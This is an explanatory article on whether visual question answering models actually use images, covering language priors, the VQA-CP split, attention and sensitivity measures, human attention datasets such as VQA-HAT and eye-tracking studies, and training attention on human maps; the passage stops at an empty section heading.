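# Whether human attention and grounding supervision make visual question answering models look at images

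## Visual question answering, language priors and what it means to look at an image

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language, such as "How many bikes are there?", and returns a short answer. Researchers have used the task since the mid-2010s to test whether a system can combine vision with language. They noticed early on that a model can get many of the answers right from the question alone. Some proposed having people mark the parts of the image that matter and training the model to favour those parts. Models trained this way score better on certain tests, but it is much less clear that they use the image more, partly because "looking at the image" can mean several things in a neural network.

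In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) defined the open-ended form of the task and collected the dataset that later researchers rebalanced and re-split. The dataset has about 614,000 questions on 204,721 photographs, each question answered by ten people. A model's answer earns a third of the credit for each person who gave the same answer, up to full credit for three or more. Almost nine in ten answers are a single word, so early models chose from a fixed list, which in this paper was the 1,000 most frequent answers.

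### Answering without the image

The best model of 2015 scored 57.75% with the question and the image, and a version that received only the question scored 50.39%. The image therefore added about seven points overall, with a gain of about two points on yes/no questions and thirteen on questions about things like colours and objects. When Agrawal and colleagues asked people to answer without seeing the image, they scored 40.81% (on a different portion of the test data), well below the question-only model. People had to rely on common sense, while the model had also learned how often each answer appeared in the dataset.

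Those frequencies make up the language prior, the distribution of answers that a model can predict from the question alone, written $P(a \mid Q)$ for an answer $a$ and a question $Q$. For example, if most of the bananas in the training photographs are yellow, a model can learn to answer "yellow" to "What color are the bananas?" because the words "color" and "bananas" occur together. It will be right whenever the bananas are yellow and wrong when they are green. When it is right, its answer is identical to that of a model that examined the fruit.

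Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is" in the original VQA dataset, and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time. Some of this bias arose because people wrote the questions while looking at the photograph, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture without one.

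Relying on a prior can be reasonable. Most bananas are yellow, so a person who can't make out a banana's color in a bad photograph would reasonably guess yellow. It becomes a problem when a model follows the prior even though the image plainly shows otherwise. In-distribution tests mostly fail to expose this because their answer frequencies match those of the training data, so the prior predicts the answers nearly as well as it did in training.

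Goyal and colleagues tried to weaken the language prior in the dataset itself. For each question, they showed workers 24 photographs similar to the original and asked for one on which the same question has a different answer. They balanced the answers question by question because evening out "yes" and "no" over the whole dataset would achieve little if the first few words of a question still predicted the answer. The new dataset, VQA v2, has two similar images with different answers for most questions. For 22% of the original questions, the workers could find no such image; for example, they could not find a banana that was not yellow. The model that won the 2016 VQA Challenge, when trained on the old data, scored 60.36% on the old data and 54.22% on the new. But a question-only model trained on VQA v2 still scored 43.01%, so much of the prior remained after the rebalancing.

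### UpDn and LXMERT

Most experiments on human-marked regions use the same base model, the Bottom-Up Top-Down model (UpDn). Anderson, He and colleagues (2017) used it to win the 2017 VQA Challenge with 70.3% accuracy, as they report in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*.

1. An object detector draws boxes around objects and other salient regions of the image. For each box $i$ it outputs a vector $v_i$ of 2,048 numbers. The detector also predicts labels such as "banana", but the VQA model uses only the vectors.
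2. A recurrent network processes the question word by word and produces a question vector $q$.
3. A small network combines each $v_i$ with $q$ into a raw score $a_i$. A softmax function turns the raw scores into attention weights $\alpha_i$, which are positive and sum to one.
4. The model averages the region vectors by these weights into one pooled visual feature, $\hat{v} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$.
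5. Separate layers transform $q$ and $\hat{v}$, and the model multiplies the results element by element: $h = f_q(q) \circ f_v(\hat{v})$. A classifier converts $h$ into a score between 0 and 1 for every candidate answer, and the highest score wins.

The model uses the question twice, first to set the attention weights and then as a direct input when it predicts the answer. The attention weights determine what goes into $\hat{v}$, but not how much $\hat{v}$ affects the answer.

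Ordinary training doesn't correct this, because it compares the answer scores with the human answers and has no term for which image regions the model uses. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) explain that associations between words are then easier to learn, because "color", "banana" and "yellow" are the same tokens every time they occur, while yellow bananas look different in every photograph. The model has to learn what those bananas have in common only from which images and answers occur together.

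Later studies usually pair UpDn with LXMERT, a transformer (Tan and Bansal, 2019). LXMERT also takes detected objects as input, 36 per image, but replaces the single attention step with a stack of layers. Some layers relate the words of the question to each other, some relate the objects to each other, and some exchange information between words and objects. Tan and Bansal pre-trained the model on 9.18 million image-and-sentence pairs. It reached 72.5% on VQA v2, against 44.3% for a language-only baseline. Unlike UpDn, LXMERT computes attention many times, so it has no single set of weights to inspect. Newer systems have long overtaken both models.

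### How VQA-CP changes the answer frequencies

VQA v2 still has one weakness, which is that its training and test questions follow the same answer frequencies. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, removed that match with a new split called VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), which contains no new questions or images. They pooled the existing training and validation questions and grouped them by question type (the first few words) and correct answer, so that "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" fall into one group if both answers are "white". They then assigned each whole group to either training or test, with about a third of the data going to the test set. In the version built from VQA v2, 99% of the content words in the test questions also occur in training.

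An invented example with two question types shows the effect.

| Question begins | Training: "yes" | Training: "no" | Test: "yes" | Test: "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there a" | 0 | 800 | 400 | 0 |
| "Does the" | 600 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

A model that learns to answer "no" after "Is there a" and "yes" after "Does the" gets all 1,400 training questions right and all 700 test questions wrong. If a model instead checks the image for what the question asks about, it should do no worse on the test than in training, since the photographs are of the same sort.

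The real split comes close to this. In the first version of VQA-CP, the usual training answer to "Is there a" questions is "no", while the correct answer in the test set is "yes". Every model that Agrawal and colleagues tried lost around 70% on these questions. Giving the most frequent training answer for each question type scored 32.06% on VQA v2 and 8.76% on the corresponding VQA-CP test, and would have scored zero if the ten human answerers always agreed. Scores also fell sharply for models with access to the image. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) measured UpDn at 64.4% on VQA v2 and 40.1% on VQA-CP.

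An out-of-distribution test like this one, which deliberately changes the answer frequencies, gives good evidence that a model has relied on the prior, but it does not measure what the model did with the image.

### Attention, sensitivity and removal

For that, researchers have used three kinds of measurement, and each corresponds to a different sense of "looking".

Attention weights are the easiest to obtain, because UpDn computes them anyway. A weight of 0.9 on the bananas means the banana vector makes up nine tenths of the weighted average. It doesn't measure how the later layers use that average.

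Sensitivity takes in the later layers as well. It asks how much the score of an answer would change if the features of a region changed slightly. Shrestha and colleagues write it as

$$S(a, v_i) = (\nabla_{v_i} P(a \mid I, Q))^{T} \mathbf{1},$$

where $I$ is the image. In words: take the slope of the answer's score with respect to each of the numbers in $v_i$, and add the slopes up. The training methods HINT and SCR both act on this quantity. It has limits of its own. A slope describes very small changes around the present input, and positive and negative slopes can cancel in the sum.

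The third measurement is to remove or replace the region and run the model again. If the answer changes, it depended on the region. If the answer stays the same, the model may still have used the region. For example, if the photograph contains two bunches of bananas, a model that relies on both would still answer "yellow" after either one is deleted. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language models, point out that such erasure tests assume the parts of an input contribute independently of each other, an assumption they decline to endorse.

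A small calculation shows how these measurements can disagree. Suppose a photograph contains a bunch of bananas and a market stall, and the model puts 0.9 of its attention on the bananas and 0.1 on the stall. For simplicity, a single number represents each region's colour: +1 for ripe bananas, −1 for green ones and 0 for the stall. The pooled visual feature is then +0.9 if the bananas are ripe and −0.9 if they are green. The question contributes 5.0 to the score for "yellow" and 1.0 to the score for "green". The image contributes half the pooled feature, which is added to the score for "yellow" and subtracted from the score for "green".

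| Bananas in the photograph | Score of "yellow" | Score of "green" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe | 5.0 + 0.45 = 5.45 | 1.0 − 0.45 = 0.55 | yellow |
| Green | 5.0 − 0.45 = 4.55 | 1.0 + 0.45 = 1.45 | yellow |

Replacing the ripe bunch with a green one changes both scores but not the answer. Anyone who inspected the attention weights would correctly conclude that the model looks in the right place, but looking there has no effect on the answer.

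Sensitivity does only somewhat better here. The score of "yellow" changes by 0.45 per unit of banana colour and by 0.05 per unit of change in the stall, so ranking regions by sensitivity also puts the bananas first, by nine to one. The answer depends on the size of the visual contribution relative to the gap of 4.0 that the question creates between "yellow" and "green". If the attention weights stayed the same but the image contributed three times the pooled feature instead of half of it, the green bunch would lower "yellow" to 2.3 and raise "green" to 3.7, and the answer would change to "green".

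UpDn multiplies the question and image parts instead of adding them as in this example, but the same thing can happen. If the question vector is near zero in the components that separate ripe bananas from green ones, almost none of the difference reaches the classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues say they train sensitivity instead of attention because the layers after the attention step may not use what it selects.

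### Plausible and faithful explanations

A map of attention weights or sensitivities over an image serves as an explanation of the model's answer, and it can be good in two different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision. A map is plausible to the extent that the regions it highlights match those people consider relevant, and faithful to the extent that they match those that determine the model's answer. In the banana example, the attention weights are highly plausible but do not faithfully explain why the model said "yellow".

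The distinction limits what human annotations can prove. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people do not know how the model works (if they did, they would not need the explanation). They also reject the idea that attention should be trusted as a built-in explanation, citing three 2019 studies that cast doubt on it. In one of their examples, developers train a component to produce explanations like those people write, which makes its output plausible but does not guarantee that it is faithful. The same seems to be true of VQA attention weights trained to resemble human maps. Because the training itself produces the resemblance, it is weak evidence of what drives the answer.

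They want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, however. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the explanation fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and set of inputs.

### From better accuracy to better grounding

Visual grounding is a model's reliance on the image regions relevant to the question when it produces its answer. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, note that some work instead treats grounding as a separate localisation task, in which the model points to the relevant region. A model can locate the region well and still answer from language priors.

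VQA-CP became the standard way to judge whether a training method had improved grounding. The reasoning was that models that rely on the prior fail the test, so a model that does better on it must be relying on the image. Selvaraju and colleagues described VQA-CP as designed to test visual grounding. They counted HINT's higher score in its favour, along with a closer match between the model's sensitivities and human attention maps.

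But Agrawal and colleagues originally expected only that a model that answers from the image would cope with changed answer frequencies. A model can also cope without using the image. In the invented table above, a model that ignores the photograph and picks "yes" or "no" at random gets about half the test questions right, while the model that learned the prior gets none right. Unlearning the prior is therefore enough to raise accuracy by about fifty points.

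Higher accuracy would reliably indicate better grounding on a test where a correct answer requires grounding. Reich and Schultz state that condition formally and conclude that out-of-distribution accuracy and grounding can each improve without the other. Experiments support this doubt for HINT and SCR. When Shrestha and colleagues trained both methods on randomly chosen regions, the gains on VQA-CP were about as large as with regions from human annotations.

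## Comparisons of human and model attention maps

Test scores don't show whether or how a model used the image, so researchers have also compared models' attention maps with records of what people look at or need to see. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) introduced the first such record for VQA, called VQA-HAT (for "human attention"), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*. They used it to test whether two leading models of the time attended to the same parts of a photograph as people did.

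### The deblurring task

Das and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a question and a blurred photograph, and rubbed parts of the photograph with the mouse, making them a little sharper with each stroke. Workers could make out enough of the blurred scene to choose where to start. The attention map for that question shows which parts the worker sharpened and by how much.

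In the first version of the task, workers saw only the question and the blurred photograph and had to type an answer. They often stopped too soon. Given the question "How many players are visible in the image?", a worker might uncover two players, answer "2" and never find the third.

The second version also showed workers the correct answer. Das and colleagues told workers to sharpen as little of the image as possible while leaving enough for someone else to answer the question. A worker who knew there were three players would keep sharpening until the third appeared.

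In the third version, workers also saw the original photograph, so they had to imagine what someone who couldn't see it would need. Das and colleagues found this a fairly counterintuitive thing to ask, although seeing the original should in principle have given the most accurate maps.

To compare the versions, they had a second group of people answer the questions from the sharpened images.

| What the second group saw | Accuracy |
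|---|---|
| Image sharpened by workers who had the question only | 75.2% |
| Image sharpened by workers who also had the answer | 78.7% |
| Image sharpened by workers who had the answer and the original photograph | 71.2% |
| The original photograph | 80.0% |

People did almost as well with the second version as with the original photograph, so Das and colleagues chose that version. The dataset covers 58,475 questions from the VQA training set and 1,374 from the validation set, marked by about 800 workers.

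The 78.7% accuracy is good evidence that the sharpened images contain enough to answer most questions. But the sharpened regions don't account for all of that accuracy, because the rest of the picture was still visible in blurred form and people can guess a fair number of answers without an image.

### Rank correlation

To compare a model's map with a human one, Das and colleagues shrank both to a grid of 14 by 14 cells, sorted the 196 cells from most to least attended, and measured how well the two orders agree. When there are no ties, the rank correlation is

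$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of cells and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of cell $i$. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

This invented example has four cells, with the bananas that the question asks about in the top left. Ranks are in brackets.

| Cell | Person | Model A | Model B | Model C |
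|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (bananas) | 0.70 (1) | 0.40 (1) | 0.28 (1) | 0.05 (4) |
| Top right | 0.15 (2) | 0.30 (2) | 0.26 (2) | 0.15 (2) |
| Bottom left | 0.10 (3) | 0.10 (4) | 0.24 (3) | 0.10 (3) |
| Bottom right | 0.05 (4) | 0.20 (3) | 0.22 (4) | 0.70 (1) |
| Rank correlation with the person | | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.8 |

Model A swaps the two least important cells, so two of its ranks are off by one. The squared differences add up to 2, and $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. Model C swaps the most and the least important cells. Its squared differences add up to 18, so $\rho = 1 - 108/60 = -0.8$.

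Model B gets a perfect rank correlation even though it spreads its attention almost evenly and puts only 28% of it on the bananas. Das and colleagues chose a measure based on order because a simple setting can make a model's weights more peaked or more even without changing the order of the cells. But a model can have a high rank correlation without concentrating on what people marked.

Ties between cells in the human maps are a smaller problem. Workers left large parts of many photographs untouched, so those cells have equal weight. Das and colleagues broke the ties by adding tiny random numbers and averaged the results over three runs. The untouched cells are therefore in random order, which keeps scores below 1 even when two people sharpen exactly the same area.

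### Saliency and the centre of the image

Das and colleagues tested two models, the Stacked Attention Network (SAN) and the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network (HieCoAtt), which led the VQA Challenge at the time. Both are older than UpDn and attend over grid cells instead of detected objects. HieCoAtt produces three maps, one each for words, phrases and the whole question. Both models learned their attention weights only through training to answer correctly, so any resemblance to human maps was a by-product.

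The comparison baseline was a saliency map, which predicts where people look when they view a picture freely for three seconds. The map does not depend on the question.

| Map compared with the human maps | Rank correlation, all validation questions | Rank correlation, centre-biased human maps removed |
|---|---|---|
| SAN | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| HieCoAtt, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| HieCoAtt, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
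| HieCoAtt, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Saliency, ignoring the question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | |

On the full set, a map that ignores the question matches human attention maps almost twice as well as the best VQA model's map does.

However, saliency maps have a strong centre bias, and human maps have a weaker one. Das and colleagues suggest that the human bias arises partly because question writers are likely to ask about a prominent object in the middle of the image. They constructed a map that marks only the centre, and it had a rank correlation of 0.877 with the saliency maps and 0.458 with the human maps. Centre bias alone could therefore account for most of the saliency maps' 0.497 correlation with the human maps.

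To control for this, they removed every human map that correlated positively with the centre map and compared the rest again, leaving questions where people needed something away from the middle of the image. Saliency's correlation with the human maps fell to −0.063, while that of HieCoAtt's whole-question map was 0.114. On these questions, VQA models match people slightly better than saliency, which does not use the question, although they had seemed to match people worse on the full set. This is what one would expect if the question has some influence on where the models attend.

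The second column is not a clear win for the models, though. The control puts saliency at a disadvantage, since any map concentrated on the centre must do badly once the human maps like it are removed. The models also lost most of their agreement with people. SAN dropped from 0.249 to 0.038, so much of its original score probably came from favouring the centre too. Even 0.114 is a weak correlation, although the 0.623 between people was measured on the full set and may not be the right ceiling here.

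### Necessary and sufficient regions

Das and colleagues also point out that different regions can be sufficient to answer the same question, a problem that no choice of measure solves. If the question is "What animal is present in the picture?" and the picture contains a cat, any region that includes the cat is sufficient, up to the whole photograph. Two maps can therefore both cover the cat and still rank the cells very differently.

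Asking for the smallest sufficient region, which is roughly what the workers had to mark, may not avoid this problem. Das and colleagues consider that region impossible to define in terms of pixels. People will still recognise the cat if some random pixels of it are blacked out, so those pixels were not necessary, and the same is true of many other sets of pixels. Das and colleagues do not say what the right units would be.

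A low correlation therefore does not show that a model lacks the evidence it needs. If a worker sharpened the cat's head and the model attends mostly to its body, the correlation may be low even though either part is enough to answer the question. A high correlation does not show that the model used the image, because attention can be on the right object while the answer comes from the question, as the banana calculation in the previous section illustrated.

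### Human gaze on images and questions

Sharpening a picture with a mouse is slow and deliberate, and people may not look at a photograph the same way when they answer a question about it. Two research groups therefore recorded eye movements. In *VQA-MHUG*, Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2021) tracked the gaze of 49 people on 3,990 questions from VQA v2, with three people per question. Participants read each question before seeing the image, and the recordings cover both. The researchers favoured questions that are easy for people and hard for models.

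They checked their maps much as Das and colleagues had. They masked 300 images so that only the parts people had looked at remained visible. Two new participants answered 62.43% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.87% for people who had seen the whole image.

Gaze maps from different participants had a rank correlation of 0.769 with each other and 0.612 with VQA-HAT maps. The sharpened regions in VQA-HAT are thus a reasonable approximation of gaze, but Sood and colleagues think they overestimate the relevant area.

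They then extracted the attention weights of five models that had placed first or second in the VQA Challenge between 2017 and 2020. Pythia combines bottom-up and top-down attention, as UpDn does. Two of the five are versions of MCAN, a transformer, one taking detected objects as input and the other grid cells. The other three models also use detected objects.

| Model | Accuracy on VQA v2 | Correlation with gaze on the image | Correlation with gaze on the question | Does similarity on the image predict correct answers? |
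|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, grid | 70.24% | 0.509 | −0.059 | Yes |
| MCAN, objects | 67.24% | 0.602 | −0.042 | No |
| Pythia | 66.00% | 0.584 | 0.251 | Yes, weakly |
| BAN | 65.91% | 0.582 | −0.132 | Yes |
| MFB | 65.06% | 0.530 | 0.225 | No |

Das and colleagues noticed that the more accurate of their two models also had attention slightly closer to that of people. The four models that use detected objects follow the same pattern, with MFB lowest and MCAN highest on both measures. The grid version of MCAN is an exception, with the highest accuracy but the lowest correlation with human gaze over the image. So a model can become more accurate while its image attention becomes less like human gaze.

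These correlations are about twice as high as those of 2016, but the human data are different, and gaze has a centre bias too. A map that marks only the image centre has a rank correlation of 0.473 with the participants' gaze, not far below the grid model's 0.509.

Sood and colleagues fitted a regression for each model to test whether it does better on the questions where its attention is more like a person's, which the averages can't show. The regression uses the similarity between the model's attention and human gaze on the text, the same similarity on the image, and the interaction of the two to predict how well the model's answer to a question agrees with the human answers.

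Similarity between human and model attention on the question text predicted accuracy for all five models. Similarity on the image did so for three of them, and for Pythia the result is borderline (a t-value of 1.83, where the threshold for a two-sided test at the 5% level is about 1.96). The link was strongest for the grid version of MCAN. Its image attention was the least human-like on average, but it was still more likely to answer correctly on questions where its attention was closer to human gaze.

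Sood and colleagues conclude that making text attention more human-like would improve VQA models. Their regression is weak support for that because they did not change any model's attention. When a question is easy, such as "What color is the bus?" for a photograph half filled by a bus, the model will probably attend to the right word and object and answer correctly, even if none of these causes the others.

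The text result is also weak evidence about whether a model uses the image. A model that answers entirely from the language prior still has to pick out the important words in the question, so human-like attention to those words could help it too.

### Attention to the objects a question requires

The second eye-tracking study, *AiR* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), scored both people and models on how much they attend to the objects that a question requires. It used GQA, a dataset whose questions come from templates applied to annotated scenes, so the relevant objects are known for each reasoning step. For "Is there a bag to the left of the girl that is wearing jeans?", those objects are the jeans, the girl and the bag.

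The researchers selected 1,422 questions on 987 images, all with relevant objects covering at most 4% of the picture. Twenty participants wore a headset with an eye tracker, read each question, saw the image for three seconds and then answered. They were right 77.64% of the time. The researchers recorded the answers along with the gaze, so they could separate the eye movements of people who answered correctly from those of people who didn't.

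Their score for attention accuracy, AiR-E, takes three steps.

1. Subtract the map's mean from every value and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Average the result inside the box around each relevant object.
3. If one of several objects is enough, take the highest of their averages; if the step needs several groups of objects, take the mean over the groups.

A score of 0 means that the object receives as much attention as an average part of the picture, and a score of 2 means that it receives two standard deviations more. *Attention in Reasoning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) extended the analysis, and the table gives its scores for three kinds of reasoning step.

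| | Finding an object | Reading off a property, such as colour | Comparing objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered correctly | 2.954 | 4.169 | 2.717 |
| People who answered wrongly | 1.980 | 2.032 | 1.856 |
| UpDn, detected objects | 1.586 | 3.241 | 1.204 |
| UpDn, grid cells | 0.145 | 0.725 | −0.110 |

With grid cells, UpDn attends to the relevant objects hardly more than to anything else, which is consistent with the low correlations of the grid models in VQA-HAT. It does much better with detected objects, partly because the object detector restricts attention to whole objects, which makes it more likely to land on the right one.

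Accurate attention does not guarantee a correct answer, however. UpDn's answers are worst on questions that involve reading off an object's property, even though its attention is most accurate at that step. It gave the correct answer an average score of only 0.287 on these questions, while 63.3% of human answers were correct. Chen and colleagues suspect that UpDn finds the object but recognises its properties poorly.

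They also tested whether answers were better on questions where attention was more accurate. For people, the correlation was 0.282 for reading off properties and 0.329 for comparisons. For UpDn with detected objects, it was 0.331 and 0.217 respectively, but practically zero (0.003) for finding objects. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the answers. With grid cells, several correlations were negative.

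The gaze data also help to explain why saliency did so well in 2016. For the 299 images with recordings for at least two different questions, the gaze maps for two questions on the same image had a rank correlation of 0.709, which means people look at much the same things whatever the question is. The question matters more as time passes, with the correlation falling from 0.678 in the first second to 0.439 in the third. Gaze was also most centred in the first second.

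A gaze map therefore contains a good deal that depends on the image rather than the question. The VQA-HAT maps may be a better standard for grounding, even though they record mouse strokes rather than gaze, because the annotators knew the answer and had to mark the evidence for it.

### Changing the attention of UpDn

All the results so far are correlations. Chen and colleagues also replaced the attention weights in a trained UpDn model. Random weights lowered its accuracy by 7.39%, and weights placed on the relevant objects raised it by 8.00%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because only the weights changed, and it shows that UpDn's answers depend on them to some extent.

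But UpDn gets about half of the GQA test questions right with its own attention weights, so most of its correct answers stayed correct when the weights were random. This is probably because random weights still give every object some share of the pooled visual feature, so information about the relevant object gets through. The language prior is also probably enough to answer some questions.

Chen and colleagues found cases of both kinds among individual answers from versions of UpDn that they had trained to attend more accurately. In one case the model attended to the wrong place but was right about a bowl, probably because paper bowls are rare. In another it attended to the wrong boys, who happened not to be wearing glasses either. In a third it attended more to brightly coloured boxes than to the shelf behind them, but still answered correctly.

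The model also gave some wrong answers when its attention was reasonable. Some of these questions involved several objects, and the model missed one. In another example, it attended to a policeman who was too small for it to recognise properly.

Another of their results suggests that agreement between maps is not in itself a good sign. They compared UpDn's maps with those of another model, MUTAN, and found a rank correlation of 0.610 on questions that both answered correctly and 0.698 on questions that both got wrong. The same distracting objects seem to mislead both models. People's gaze, by contrast, was more similar when they were right than when they were wrong.

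### Large vision-language models

Most current systems are large language models that receive an image as a series of tokens alongside the text. They compute attention in many layers, each with several parallel "heads", so they don't produce a single map to compare with a human one. Researchers must choose a layer or head, or find another way to make a map.

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, studied how much a model's architecture affects the match between its attention and people's, using image description rather than VQA. They recorded the gaze of 49 people on 200 photographs. Some participants described the whole scene, and others described what a person in the picture was paying attention to. The researchers trained four small models on the same data for both tasks, combining each of two kinds of image encoder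 with either a recurrent or a transformer text decoder.

Attention maps from the models with recurrent decoders agreed with human maps 81–89% as well as two people's maps agreed with each other. For the models with transformer decoders, the figure was 47–74%, even though the researchers picked the best-matching of 32 heads for each.

Yet the recurrent models adapted less to the task. Their maps for the two tasks on the same image correlated at 0.745 and 0.767, compared with 0.658 for people and about 0.35 for the transformers. So the models with more human-like maps were also those whose attention depended least on the task. The saliency map in VQA-HAT was an extreme case of this pattern.

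The percentages are necessary because raw correlations are of little use for comparing studies. Christian and colleagues found that agreement between two people was at most 0.272, while Sood and colleagues found 0.769. The two studies used different tasks and prepared their maps differently.

Researchers can also ask a model in words where it would look. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) had models point to the places they would examine, either to search for an object or in free viewing, and compared the points with the gaze of people who did the same. A Qwen model's free-viewing points correlated at 0.48 with free-viewing gaze and 0.35 with search gaze. Both groups of people saw the same pictures, so a preference for prominent objects would tend to raise both correlations, and the gap between them is more informative than either.

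*Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (Wang and Vallejo, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's predictions of attention broadly matched where ten people looked in 33 images. Such studies measure how well a model can predict where people look, not which parts of the image it uses for its own answers.

*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on VQA. The study used TextVQA, whose questions are about writing in photographs, because the correct answer has a definite location that can be marked with a box. It examined the attention weights of BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, four open models from 2023.

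They first recorded how much attention the model gives to each part of the image as it begins its answer, then divided this by the attention it gives to the same part when told to write a general description of the image. The division corrects for places that attract attention regardless of the question, much like the centre-bias control in VQA-HAT. Finally, they added up the results inside the box containing the answer and divided by the average total for all boxes of the same size.

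The ratio was clearly above 1 in most layers of all four models, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for correct ones. Judging by attention weights, these models usually attend to the right place even when they answer wrongly.

A ratio above 1 is a fairly low standard, though. If the box covers 0.4% of the image, a ratio of 5 would leave about 98% of this adjusted attention outside the box.

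Zhang and colleagues argue that the models fail because they cannot make out small details. When they supplied an enlarged crop of the marked box along with the full image, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 39.38% to 69.95% on the smallest text (boxes under 0.5% of the image), but only from 50.65% to 56.96% on the largest. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, also gained about ten points on the smallest text. The crop both enlarges the text and shows the model where to look, so this experiment alone cannot separate the two effects. Together with the attention ratios, however, the results make poor resolution the more likely cause.

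Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, searched for the parts of the image that most affect the model's answer, without using attention weights. Blurring these parts lowers the answer's probability the most, and restoring them to a blurred image raises it the most. LLaVA-1.5 sometimes answered counting questions correctly when these parts were irrelevant to the question, and sometimes incorrectly when they were relevant.

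They also blurred the entire image. On MMVP, a set of 300 questions about images that a common image encoder fails to tell apart, blurring lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's original answer by less than 30% in about a quarter of cases. For Cambrian, another model, this happened in only 3.3% of cases. An attention map could not show this difference, because it always highlights something, even if the answer would hardly change without the image.

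Xing and colleagues argue that human attention is not very relevant for analysing models, since deep networks often reach decisions differently from people. This seems right if the aim is to find which regions determine an answer. But visual grounding also requires that those regions be the relevant ones, and deciding that still requires some human judgement about the image.

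## Training attention weights on human maps

If a model attends to different parts of an image than people do, researchers can use attention alignment, which trains the model's attention weights to match human cues (importance scores over the image's regions). There is some reason to expect this to help, because a trained UpDn model answered more questions correctly when Chen and colleagues moved its attention weights onto the relevant objects. But they had to supply those objects for every question, whereas a model trained by attention alignment should find them itself.

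### The attention loss

Ordinary training minimises an answer loss, which measures how far the model's answer scores are from the human answers. Attention alignment usually adds a second term:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \sum_i c_i \ln\frac{c_i}{\alpha_i}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the cue for region $i$, scaled so that the cues sum to one, and $\alpha_i$ is the model's attention weight for that region. $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the cues and the weights are identical and grows as they differ more. Some researchers use squared differences instead, or compare only how the cues and the weights rank the regions.

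Suppose a photograph has three regions, and someone asks what color the bananas are.

| Region | Human cue | Attention before training | Attention after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Market stall | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Shop sign | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Divergence from the cues | | 0.61 | 0.04 |

The slope of the divergence with respect to each region's raw score, before the softmax, is $\alpha_i - c_i$, which does not involve the answer. At the start, this slope is −0.5 for the bananas, +0.5 for the stall and 0 for the sign. Training therefore pushes the bananas' score up and the stall's down, and leaves the sign's alone.

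### Objects and maps marked by people

For *VQS*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2017) asked annotators to choose the whole objects that answer a question. The annotators saw the question, its answer and the outlines of the objects in the photograph. For "Is this street empty?", they chose the cars. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk often disagreed about questions on activities, so the researchers trained ten students in person instead. The dataset covers 96,508 questions, about a quarter of the VQA training and validation questions at the time.

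Gan and colleagues used a simple base model that scores 18 candidate answers and has no attention step. They trained a separate attention network to match the chosen objects, then gave its output to the base model as an additional input. Accuracy rose from 67.49% to 68.94%. Accuracy was 68.42% when they trained the attention network on VQA-HAT maps instead, and 68.65% when they trained it on boxes drawn around the chosen objects.

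The gain of 1.45 points is weak evidence that the human cues help, because the base model had no attention. Gan and colleagues do not report a version whose attention network learned only from the answers, so some or all of the gain may come from adding attention of any kind. The comparison between cues is fairer, but the differences are about half a point or less. Gan and colleagues attribute VQA-HAT's lower score to its rough maps, which often cover small parts of objects mixed with background. VQA-HAT also covers fewer questions, which may have contributed. They did not measure whether the model's attention became more like people's.

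In *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering*, Qiao, Dong and Xu (2017) objected that object outlines are poor cues for questions like "Is it a sunny day?", which depend on more than one object. They preferred the human attention maps in VQA-HAT, but those cover only about a tenth of the original VQA questions. They therefore trained a network on these maps and used it to generate similar ones for every question in VQA v2.

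The predicted maps had a rank correlation of 0.668 with human maps, higher than the 0.623 between two people's maps. This can happen because a network trained on many people's maps learns something like their average, which tends to be closer to each person's map than another person's map is.

Training a VQA model called MLB on these cues raised its accuracy from 61.55% to 61.66% with one attention map, and from 61.84% to 61.99% with two. Qiao and colleagues conclude that human-like supervision helps. Adding a second attention map without supervision raised accuracy by 0.29 points, about twice the larger gain from supervision. The paper reports one score per model and doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs, so gains as small as those from supervision could be due to chance.

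Qiao and colleagues' loss compares the human map with a refined map, which the model produces by passing the weights that combine the image features through extra layers. Those layers could learn to draw a human-like map while the weights themselves change little, so it is also unclear how much the loss trained the weights. They show examples of better maps but do not report how closely the trained VQA model's attention matches people's overall.

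### More similar maps and unchanged accuracy

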